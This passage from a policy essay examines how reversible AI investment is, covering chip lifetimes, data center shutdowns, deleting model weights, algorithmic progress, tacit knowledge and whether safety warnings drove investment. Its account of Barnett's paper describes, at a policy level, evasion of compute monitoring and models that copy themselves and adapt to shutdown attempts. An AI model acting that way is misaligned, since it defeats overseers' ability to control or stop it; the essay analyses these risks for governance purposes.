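Fast growth keeps the stock of chips young. At the current growth rate and a five-year life, the average working chip is about one year old, compared with two and a half years if installations had been flat. Without replacement, the capacity would therefore last for nearly a full chip lifetime and then disappear quickly. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 also suggests a young stock, since companies would have installed about two-thirds of it that year.

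Chips don't all stop working at the same age, so the decline would be more gradual. A halt would probably also keep them in use longer. Owners now retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. By one estimate that Goedecke cites, a newer chip draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work. If nobody could buy the newer chip, owners would have little reason to switch off the old one, so eight years may be a better guess than five for a chip's working life after a halt.

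Growth could also slow without a halt. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world economy, and doubts that the pace can continue for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Slower growth would leave an older stock of hardware, which would wear out sooner once installation stopped.

Even so, a halt would make a large difference well before the old chips wore out. At the current growth rate and with a five-year chip life, two years without new chips would leave the world with 95% of today's capacity. Without the halt, it would have more than six times today's capacity, so the halt would leave it with about 15% of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

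The same arithmetic limits how long a burst of extra investment matters. If installations keep growing at this rate, the chips from one year make up about 61% of all working capacity at the end of that year, 24% a year later and 10% a year after that. If warnings about AI persuaded someone to buy more chips in 2023, those chips would be a tiny part of today's capacity. Any lasting effect would have to come from something else, such as a model trained on them, a new chip factory, or a company that kept buying.

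### What a government could undo

In practice, governments have tried to stop new sites, nearly always at the local level. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year. The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn after residents objected, and Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Local votes against data centers continued in the November 2026 elections.

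These figures overstate how much capacity opponents have prevented. Most of the money had only been proposed, some of the projects were only delayed, and developers can move to other sites. Tucson's developer kept pursuing its site without the city's help, and Microsoft said it would look for another location nearby. Companies can also take over each other's abandoned plans. When Oracle pulled back from expanding a site in Abilene, Texas, Microsoft and Meta were in talks to secure capacity there, according to Particle News.

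Even a national ban on new sites would not cause the halt in installation that the formula assumes, because companies could keep putting better chips into existing buildings. If a new chip does two and a half times as much work per watt, refitting a site multiplies its capacity by two and a half without using more electricity. To shrink capacity, a government would have to restrict the chips themselves, at the factory, the border or the point of sale.

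Cutting the power works much faster. A large data center is hard to hide and cannot run without power from the grid or its own plant. The site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. A later government could switch such a site back on as easily as an earlier one had switched it off, and as easily as Trump ended Biden's order.

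A government could also gather chips in fewer places, or buy them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. The American government could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing power through a few firms, though not chips abroad or used chips that pass to owners nobody tracks. Seizing chips would be expensive because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

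Limits on how companies use their chips may be the most practical option. The same chips can train an advanced model, run an existing one or choose which advertisements to show. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A limit on the largest training runs would leave most owners free to earn money from their chips, so it should provoke less resistance than a shutdown. But it would be easier to evade than a shutdown, because inspectors can check whether a building has power more easily than what its chips are doing.

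These options make hardware more reversible under Schubert and Garfinkel's definition than the ratchet comparison suggests. The obstacle is that the government would have to give up revenue and political support, both of which tend to grow as companies build more.

### If investors stopped first

Investors could also end the boom without any new rule. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that by the third quarter, the five largest builders would together spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Stanciuc reported that by October, Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than they generated. Companies in that position depend more on lenders and shareholders, who may become unwilling to keep funding them. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that a new data center typically earns back its cost within a few quarters,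 which would make a collapse less likely.

A collapse would stop new installations, as a ban would, but it would affect existing chips differently. Under a ban, chips would become scarce and owners would look after them. In a collapse, demand for computing would fall and bankrupt owners would sell their chips cheaply. The buyers could charge less for computing than the previous owners did, because they would not have to recover the chips' original cost. AI services might even become cheaper for a few years, although fewer companies could afford to train the next large model.

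The American railroad boom is a precedent. Goedecke writes that companies built more than 30,000 miles of track in five years before the crash of 1873, and about a third of the companies then went bankrupt. The survivors bought the lines cheaply and ran trains on them for the next century.

During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than their customers needed, and two of the largest, WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the fiber carried no traffic at first. But it stayed in the ground, new owners bought it for a fraction of its cost, and better equipment at each end let the same strands carry much more data. The fiber helped make internet access cheap and fast in the following decade. The servers that dot-com companies had bought, by contrast, were out of date within a few years.

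AI chips are more like those servers than like the fiber or the railroads. Brightman points out that steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years. If the AI boom ended in 2027, most of the chips would probably be out of use by 2035, but many of the buildings, power lines and chip factories would remain. A second boom could then start faster than the first, because companies would need to buy new chips but would already have buildings and power for them.

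## Can trained models and the knowledge behind them be taken back?

Premise 3, that nobody can undo the results of capability investment, is strongest for trained models and the knowledge of how to build them. Chips wear out and large data centers are hard to hide, but a model's weights are a file, which does not wear out and is easier to hide. Every copy works as well as the original, even after thirty years.

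### Why a model is hard to delete

The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, the August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That much data fits on a portable hard drive. During training, the thousands of chips involved hold many copies of the weights at once, and developers save more copies at intervals.

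A careful company might manage to delete every copy of a model, but it would struggle to prove it had. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could watch the destruction of a missile and know that one fewer existed. An inspector who watches a company erase a drive learns nothing about what is on other drives. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but Barnett points out that someone could still have taken a copy by a route the records missed, and that the developer could do this much more easily than an outside thief. The paper calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

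How much this matters depends on who wants the deletion. A government dealing with a company on its own territory can search the company's offices, question its staff and threaten prosecution, and may settle for reasonable confidence that no copy remains. Two rival governments that each suspect the other of keeping a copy need to be closer to certain.

Controlling hardware is a poor backup. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it once it is trained. A government that easily found the site where a company trained a model might have no hope of finding every place that could run it.

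Whether a model can be taken back depends heavily on how many people hold its weights. When a company keeps the weights to itself and customers use the model over the internet, the company can end public access in a day. It can also delete the weights, though outsiders would have to trust that it had done so. For a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett would want governments at least to monitor what the developer runs and to watch for copying from then on. Even that could be too late if someone had copied the weights before the monitoring began.

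A company may instead share the weights with a few partners, such as a cloud provider or a government agency. The authorities would then know whom to ask and might be able to prevent further copying, but it would be extremely difficult to confirm that no partner had already passed the weights on. Stolen weights would be harder still to take back, because nobody has a list of who holds the copies.

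Open release is the clearest case of irreversibility. A site like Hugging Face could remove a model's page, but this would affect only new downloads, and people have already downloaded DeepSeek's R1 millions of times. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using an openly released model if it is small enough to run on unmonitored chips.

The paper also considers models that could run without human help, obtain computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some of these models might spread widely while doing little harm. But stopping a dangerous one could require measures such as shutting down the global internet, which a report from the research organization RAND has explored. Barnett thinks even such measures might not work.

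### Old models

A model becomes unimportant long before it loses its abilities, because users move to better models. Within a year or two, hardly anyone would notice if the old one disappeared. If an equally good open-weight model would have come out nine months later anyway, the earlier release only gave people that capability nine months sooner. The release then makes little lasting difference, unless someone did lasting harm during those months or other developers built on the model.

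A model that can help someone make a toxin in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2036, and will probably be cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of AI ability had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Competition, better hardware and more efficient methods caused the drop. Some of those savings require switching to a newer model, but better hardware also makes old models cheaper to run.

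People can also make an old model more capable by training it further or connecting it to better tools. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause direct harm or to help build a system that would.

Better defenses can reduce some of these dangers. Once software companies fix the flaws an old model can find, its hacking skills become less useful. Biological knowledge may stay dangerous for longer, since a vaccine or treatment takes years to develop and may never arrive.

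### Barnett's fifteen pathways

*The Closing Window* asks whether governments that decided AI development had become too dangerous would still be able to restrain it. The answer depends on what they would have to do. The paper assumes a demanding international regime, based on an agreement that Barnett and other MIRI researchers proposed in 2025:

- States prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of compute.
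- Owners move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for prohibited training.
- Governments track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- Governments restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training better models with less compute.
- Each country lets the others verify that it is complying.

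People could keep using existing models under the regime, which would make it less costly and more popular. The regime focuses on training because a ban on running a dangerous model would require governments to monitor even small groups of chips.

Barnett then describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime, and grades how reversible each would be.

| Pathway | What would go wrong | Barnett's grade |
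|---|---|---|
| Untracked existing chips | Smuggling, stockpiling or secret military sites hide too many chips | Difficult |
| Untracked new chips | Production spreads beyond today's few factories | Difficult |
| Evasion of monitoring | Operators get around the checks, or rivals stop trusting them | Reversible |
| Distributed training | Developers train one large model across many small sites | Difficult |
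| Algorithmic progress | A dangerous model needs less compute than the limit allows | Almost impossible |
| New paradigms and inference scaling | A new approach, or letting models run for longer, makes up for less training | Almost impossible |
| Failed research restrictions | Researchers keep improving methods despite the rules | Difficult |
| Development of a dangerous model | Governments cannot verify that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
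| Release of a dangerous model | People run it on chips that nobody monitors | Almost impossible |
| Release of an autonomous model | The model spreads and keeps running without human help | Almost impossible |
| Dependence and public support | People and businesses come to rely on AI and oppose restraint | Difficult |
| Company influence | AI companies lobby against limits | Reversible |
| Refusal of verification | A major power won't admit inspectors | Reversible |
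| Weak enforcement | Violators expect no serious consequences | Reversible |
| Geopolitical change | More countries build advanced AI, or major powers go to war | Difficult |

Barnett rates five pathways as "almost impossible" to reverse, six as "difficult" and four as "reversible". The five almost impossible ones all involve models or methods. None of the hardware problems is rated worse than difficult, and most of the political ones are rated reversible. By these ratings, the claim that capability investment is irreversible is too broad.

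These grades are one researcher's judgments. Barnett doesn't estimate what reversing each pathway would cost or how long it would take. The paper also isn't entirely consistent about chips. Barnett grades losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere that the widespread proliferation of chips "might be effectively irreversible". Barnett also works for an organization whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development. Someone with less interest in a halt might have graded some pathways differently, though that doesn't make Barnett's grades wrong.

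Some of the grades look debatable. Company influence is reversible in principle, since voters and courts have broken up powerful companies before. But it tends to grow with revenue, and the paper's own forecast is that AI companies will become more powerful. The spread of chips may be easier to reverse than Barnett suggests, if governments can track new ones. Most of the chips already in unknown hands would be out of use within about eight years, or somewhat later if a ban made owners reluctant to discard them.

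Tracking new chips is also more practical, because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and they depend on a small number of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. China's difficulties show how hard it is to get around this concentrated supply chain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes an estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

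However, the world's AI computing capacity is growing so quickly that even a small untracked share could become a problem. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a steady 1% escaped tracking and growth continued at that rate, the untracked capacity would be almost 18 times larger after three years. Whether it was enough for a training run would depend on its absolute size, not its share of the world's total. Barnett similarly points out that the number of AI chips in small countries is rising fast, even though most of the world's AI chips are still in American data centers.

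According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, evading monitoring and refusing verification, are reversible. A country might refuse inspectors for three years and then change its mind, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

This makes the asymmetry argument stronger than the usual comparison of rules with products. Restoring a lapsed rule doesn't undo what people did during the lapse. American federal oversight of advanced models lapsed for more than sixteen months between Biden's order and Trump's, and the damage seems limited because no model of that period was capable of causing a catastrophe. A lapse of the same length could matter much more later.

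But the argument is also a reason to value short-lived rules. If a rule prevents the release of a dangerous model for two years, and defenses improve enough in that time to make the release harmless, repealing the rule afterward doesn't cancel the benefit.

Barnett's regime is much stricter than any AI rule now in force. Barnett acknowledges that laws based on liability or company reports don't depend on such comprehensive monitoring. California can require a developer to publish a safety plan even if thousands of smuggled chips are running in another country. The fifteen pathways therefore concern whether governments could still stop AI development, which is harder than regulating it.

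Nobody knows where the points of no return are. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognize such a point only after passing it. Some of these points could equally be further away than Barnett fears, so this uncertainty is a better argument for caution than for any particular deadline.

### How quickly methods improve and spread

Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training because the same capability needs less compute every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The lower figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the higher figure, as the top of a range of about 16 to 60. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later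 stages of training.

Both figures are uncertain. MIRI drew a line through the models that needed the least compute for their level of ability at the time. Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that such lines often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a similarly wide spread when it measured how much more capable models became at a fixed training budget. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

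Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6 when the data and the size of the model stay the same.

How long a compute limit could work depends heavily on the estimate used. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows how long it would be before 100 chips of the same kind were enough, if research continued and each rate held steady.

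| Yearly reduction in compute | Who estimates it | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | About 15 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | About 6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's upper figure | Under 2 years |

A limit on large training runs could outlast several governments at the slow end, but might fail within a single presidential term at the fast end.

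The calculation probably overstates the danger from small groups of chips, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. If the trend held up to 10²³ operations, roughly the scale of a major model a few years ago, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

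The same paper attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. If this is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using more compute, and a cap on training runs would slow algorithmic progress too. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but warns that the experiments were tiny, so the result for large models depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

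Better data is another likely source of the gains. Developers now filter their training data carefully and often train a new model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Because distillation requires a stronger model, a halt among the leading developers would slow the followers who rely on it, but only after they had learned what they could from existing models.

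DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a rival can catch up. It appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1 and seems to have used less training compute. OpenAI had not published its method but had shown that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek then published its own method, which nobody can now withdraw. At the end of 2026, the best downloadable models were still some months behind the leading closed ones.

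Because leads are short, secrecy doesn't contain a discovery for long, and governments have little time to react to a dangerous advance. But each advance also makes less difference, because somebody else would probably have made it within a year. Although the knowledge is permanent, any one investor may have brought it forward by only a few months.

Governments could still influence what researchers discover next. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research, and notes that relatively few people can advance the most capable models. Such restrictions would be hard to verify, since researchers can move abroad and a state might run a secret program. They also would not take back anything already published.

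### Could people forget how to build it?

Published methods are only part of what a developer knows. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, which lets them store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what they haven't put into words, and perhaps can't. The usual example is riding a bicycle, because most people who can ride couldn't write instructions that would teach a beginner to do it.

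The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi came up with the definition while studying nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they described as largely wrong the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because the physics is in every university library. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for long enough, the people with the practical skills would die without passing them on. Documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

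Their full study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, relies on three kinds of evidence. The first is the Manhattan Project, where physicists understood the theory but badly underestimated the rest of the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 scientists with 20 assistants. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, many working on engineering problems nobody had expected.

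MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models were only approximations and that using them well took judgment, which people acquired by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their own designs tested.

The spread of the bomb supports them too. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and tried to copy it, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain's program also took longer than the American one. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

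Buying modern equipment didn't remove the problem. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but after more than fifteen years it still had no working nuclear weapon in 1991. MacKenzie blames a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq's plutonium.

This evidence has weaknesses, several of which the study acknowledges. Most of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from missing design skills. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that computers could not replace experience. And most countries that later built a hydrogen bomb took that step faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge may matter less once a country has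 an atomic bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a qualified sense, after a break of about two generations. Even then, people would know that the bomb was possible, which would spare them much of the doubt and wasted effort of the first attempt. Some of the skills would survive in nuclear power stations and in industries that use explosives, and a group that wanted only a crude weapon might find a shortcut. The loss of skill would slow any attempt to rebuild, but governments would still have to control nuclear materials and give countries reasons not to want a bomb.

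Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), took a similar view, calling a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. For example, designers at the US government's Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to all the documents from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. Dennis also stresses that tacit knowledge can become explicit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory needed one technician with an unusual gift for it. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to operate it.

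An American experiment in the 1960s is a partial counterexample. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to find out whether such people could produce a credible design, and they did. The experiment showed that design skills were easier to acquire than the government might have hoped, but it did not test manufacturing skills because nobody built the bomb.

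Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* suggests that people can give up a technology without forgetting how to make it. It argues that technologies are abandoned because they stop being useful, and that the knowledge can remain in a library without doing harm. This fairly describes how most technologies disappear, but it offers little help with advanced AI, which companies and governments find more useful every year.

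### What happened when the United States stopped testing

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) has newer evidence on how a weapons program decays. It treats irreversibility as a spectrum. At one end, a country dismantles its warheads but keeps the parts, factories and staff. At the other, it gives up everything it would need to start again, possibly including nuclear power. No point on the spectrum guarantees that a determined country could never rearm.

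On this account, a weapons program is held together by links between materials, skills, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are needed. In "weak decline", production stops but the other elements stay in place, so restarting is fairly easy. In "strong decline", the equipment is gone, the experts have left and the organizations have moved on to other work.

The United States came closer to strong decline in the 1990s than its government intended. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nuclear weapons lost their importance to senior officials, and careers in the field became less attractive. Closing the Rocky Flats plant ended production of one type of warhead, and officials estimated that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least twelve years. Congress was so worried about the loss of expertise that it set up several inquiries.

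Nuclear testing is the clearest example of this. The United States last tested in 1992, and the following year President Clinton ordered the Energy Department to stay ready to test again within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. Even so, by 2016 a former associate director at Los Alamos, John Hopkins, thought the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". A 2021 report from Johns Hopkins University also concluded that the country would struggle to test on schedule.

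Ritchie's case complicates the ratchet comparison, in which capability stays where it is unless someone pushes it back. A rich government paid to keep a capability and still lost much of it through lack of practice. If AI developers stopped training large models for a decade, some of their ability to do so would probably fade too.

### Is AI like the bomb?

Training a leading model takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Teams have to notice when a run on tens of thousands of chips is going wrong, decide which small experiments to trust, and choose the right mix of data. Companies also keep much of their explicit knowledge secret. So a newcomer with all the published papers and enough chips would probably fail a few times before matching the leaders.

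The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for finished models. A blueprint for a bomb is useless without people who can build one, as the Soviet Union learned over several years. Model weights are already the finished product, so anyone who downloads them gets the results of their makers' skill without having to acquire it, and can make a million more copies at almost no cost. The need for tacit knowledge, which slowed nuclear proliferation, therefore does little to slow the spread of finished models.

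AI researchers also have more ways to keep in practice. They publish much of their work, along with the code, and thousands of companies and universities train small models for ordinary purposes. A failed experiment on a small model costs little, whereas a nuclear test is expensive and hard to conceal. These activities would preserve far more skill during a halt than nuclear power stations preserve for bomb design. (Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of plutonium, which is one reason Barnett's regime relies so heavily on controlling them.)

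AI systems may be the biggest difference, because they can increasingly supply the missing skill. *AI software progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added code that would normally take very high effort on about 8% of their working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that AI was helping them. A team that had lost its most experienced engineers could ask a model to diagnose a failed training run. The model file would then preserve some of what those engineers knew, much as a machine now preserves the skill of the gifted laboratory technicians.

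This replacement is still incomplete. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But the trend makes a long-lasting loss of skill unlikely. Once a model can do most AI research by itself, Barnett notes, restrictions on human researchers will achieve far less, and anyone who keeps a copy of such a model will still be able to do that research.

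A halt would also have to last a long time. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined two generations without nuclear weapons work, and American test readiness took a couple of decades to decay. Few proposals for slowing AI involve a halt that long. After a pause of two or three years, nearly all the people who can train advanced models today would still be working, and most would remember how.

### Which results are the hardest to undo?

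The table ranks the results of capability investment from most to least reversible. The order is a judgment and applies to ordinary models.

| Result | What it would take to undo | What happens if nobody tries |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centers | Cutting the power | Most go out of use within five to eight years |
| Weights that one company holds | Deleting them, without proof for rivals | They matter less, but keep their abilities |
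| Chips that nobody tracks | Finding them | They wear out too, unless new ones replace them |
| Tacit knowledge | Stopping the work for decades | It survives as long as people or AI systems use it |
| Published methods | Nothing realistic | Better methods replace them or build on them |
| Openly released weights | Deleting every copy | They matter less, but keep their abilities |

Hardware is the easiest of the three to take back, followed by knowledge and then released models. Published methods are as permanent as released weights, but using them to build an advanced model takes skill and many chips, which a government might be able to restrict. Running a released model takes little of either. If a model is so dangerous that a single remaining copy could cause a catastrophe, it should be ranked with released models even while only one company holds it.

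Premise 3 is therefore true of published methods and openly released weights, but false or doubtful of much of the rest. Most of the trillions that companies have spent or committed will pay for chips, buildings and power, which governments can switch off and which eventually wear out. The permanent results can be cheap by comparison, as the low cost of training R1's base model shows. So total spending on AI is a poor measure of how much irreversible change it causes.

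## How much AI investment did warnings about AI cause?

Released models and published methods may be permanent, but this is an argument against drawing attention to AI only if the attention led to investment that would not otherwise have happened. Early warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) helped start DeepMind and OpenAI. Warnings from 2023 onward seem to have had much less effect on investment, because the boom had already begun.

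Warnings are only one source of attention to AI, along with new products, company marketing and the argument that AI will decide which country is strongest. These sources are hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world in May 2023, admirers mobbed him for selfies and business advice. Fortune (2023) linked his reception to the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That month Altman also told the US Senate that AI could do serious harm and should require a license. An investor who heard all this could have been responding to the product, the marketing or the warning.

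No published study appears to separate the effect of warnings on AI investment from the effect of other attention, and doing so would be difficult. The best-known warning of 2023 was an open letter on March 22 that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, so a jump in funding that spring could be a response to either. The evidence therefore consists mostly of accounts of how AI companies were founded. Some rest on documents from the time, and others on what people said years later.

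### The founders who were worried about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, has been warning about superintelligence since the early 2000s. Alton's *The end is nigh* credits him with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel. The founders met Thiel in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

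Emails about OpenAI's founding became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this message along with others about DeepMind. That November Musk wrote that he was getting involved because, if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* also describes Musk's first idea for a name, Freemind, which he meant as the opposite of DeepMind's approach.

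These emails are strong evidence of motive because the founders wrote them privately, before anyone had a reputation to protect or a lawsuit to consider. They show that Musk feared both AI itself and the prospect of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, controlling it. DeepMind, which grew partly out of warnings about AI, thus provoked the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Windows Central, extends the chain to Anthropic, which a group of OpenAI staff left to create.

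Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is weaker evidence, although people cite it more often. In a February 2023 post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He wrote that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, so his claim about that decision deserves some trust. But he was also needling a critic, and it is hard to believe that someone who invented none of the methods did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

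Musk now says the plan backfired. He told The Economist that founding OpenAI sped up the race, partly because Anthropic later split from it (*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, The News International, 2026). Musk owns a rival company and had recently lost his case against OpenAI, so he is hardly neutral. Still, he was criticizing his own decision, and he had worried about this outcome early on. In a 2016 email on Field's list, he told Nvidia's chief executive that he hoped OpenAI was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

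Early donations to OpenAI were small by later standards. Musk gave less than $45 million, and other donors gave a little over $90 million, before Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. But an early donation can matter more than later money if nobody else would have provided it. Altman told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project, according to Fortune (2025). If so, ordinary investors would probably not have funded OpenAI. But they were already funding less ambitious AI research. Facebook had opened an AI laboratory in 2013, after neural networks became much better at recognizing images.

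### Did safety arguments recruit the talent?

OpenAI seems to have attracted more recruits through ambition than through fear. "The pitch was just come build AGI," Altman said in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI* (2025), and he thought it worked because it put off everyone except original thinkers. This is only Altman's recollection, and some recruits may still have come to care about AGI through the warnings.

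Anthropic is a clearer case. Its founders presented it as a safety company, and people who shared their worries provided much of the early money. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime donor to AI safety groups, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major funder of similar causes, led the next, which raised $580 million. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Musk was calling Anthropic the front-runner and admitting that he had been wrong about it.

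Safety research also contributed directly to capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior was better. They wanted to make systems do what people intend. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough that millions of people tried it.

### Governments and "Situational Awareness"

Karnofsky feared that national security officials would recognize the power of AI but miss the danger. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, presented officials with both. It argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that nobody yet knew how to control superintelligence, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge through something like the Manhattan Project.

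Five months later, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended that kind of program. The timing suggests influence but doesn't establish it, since the commission's job is to look for Chinese threats and it might have made the recommendation anyway. Congress did not create the program. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 borrowed the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research at national laboratories.

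The most traceable financial result of the essays is Aschenbrenner's investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which held more than $1.5 billion by 2025. But a fund that buys existing shares gives no new money to the companies. Higher share prices do make it easier for them to raise some.

Governments had reasons besides the warnings to care about AI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI would rule the world, a remark that *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes as typical of how leaders see such races. China published its plan to lead the world in AI the same year, after DeepMind's AlphaGo program had impressed officials there by beating the best human Go players.

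Britain's record complicates the asymmetry argument. Around the time of its AI safety summit in November 2023, the government tripled its budget for AI research computers to £300 million, so attention to AI's dangers and investment in its capabilities increased together. But in 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects while keeping the safety institute. It revived the largest of those projects a year later.

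### Would the money have come anyway?

The commercial explanation is that companies invested because AI was visibly improving and looked profitable, and the dates support it. On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email quoted by Willison (2026) that he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do so before its rival Stability did, and thought the release would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google was treating it as an emergency. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI. The open letter calling for a pause appeared two months later.

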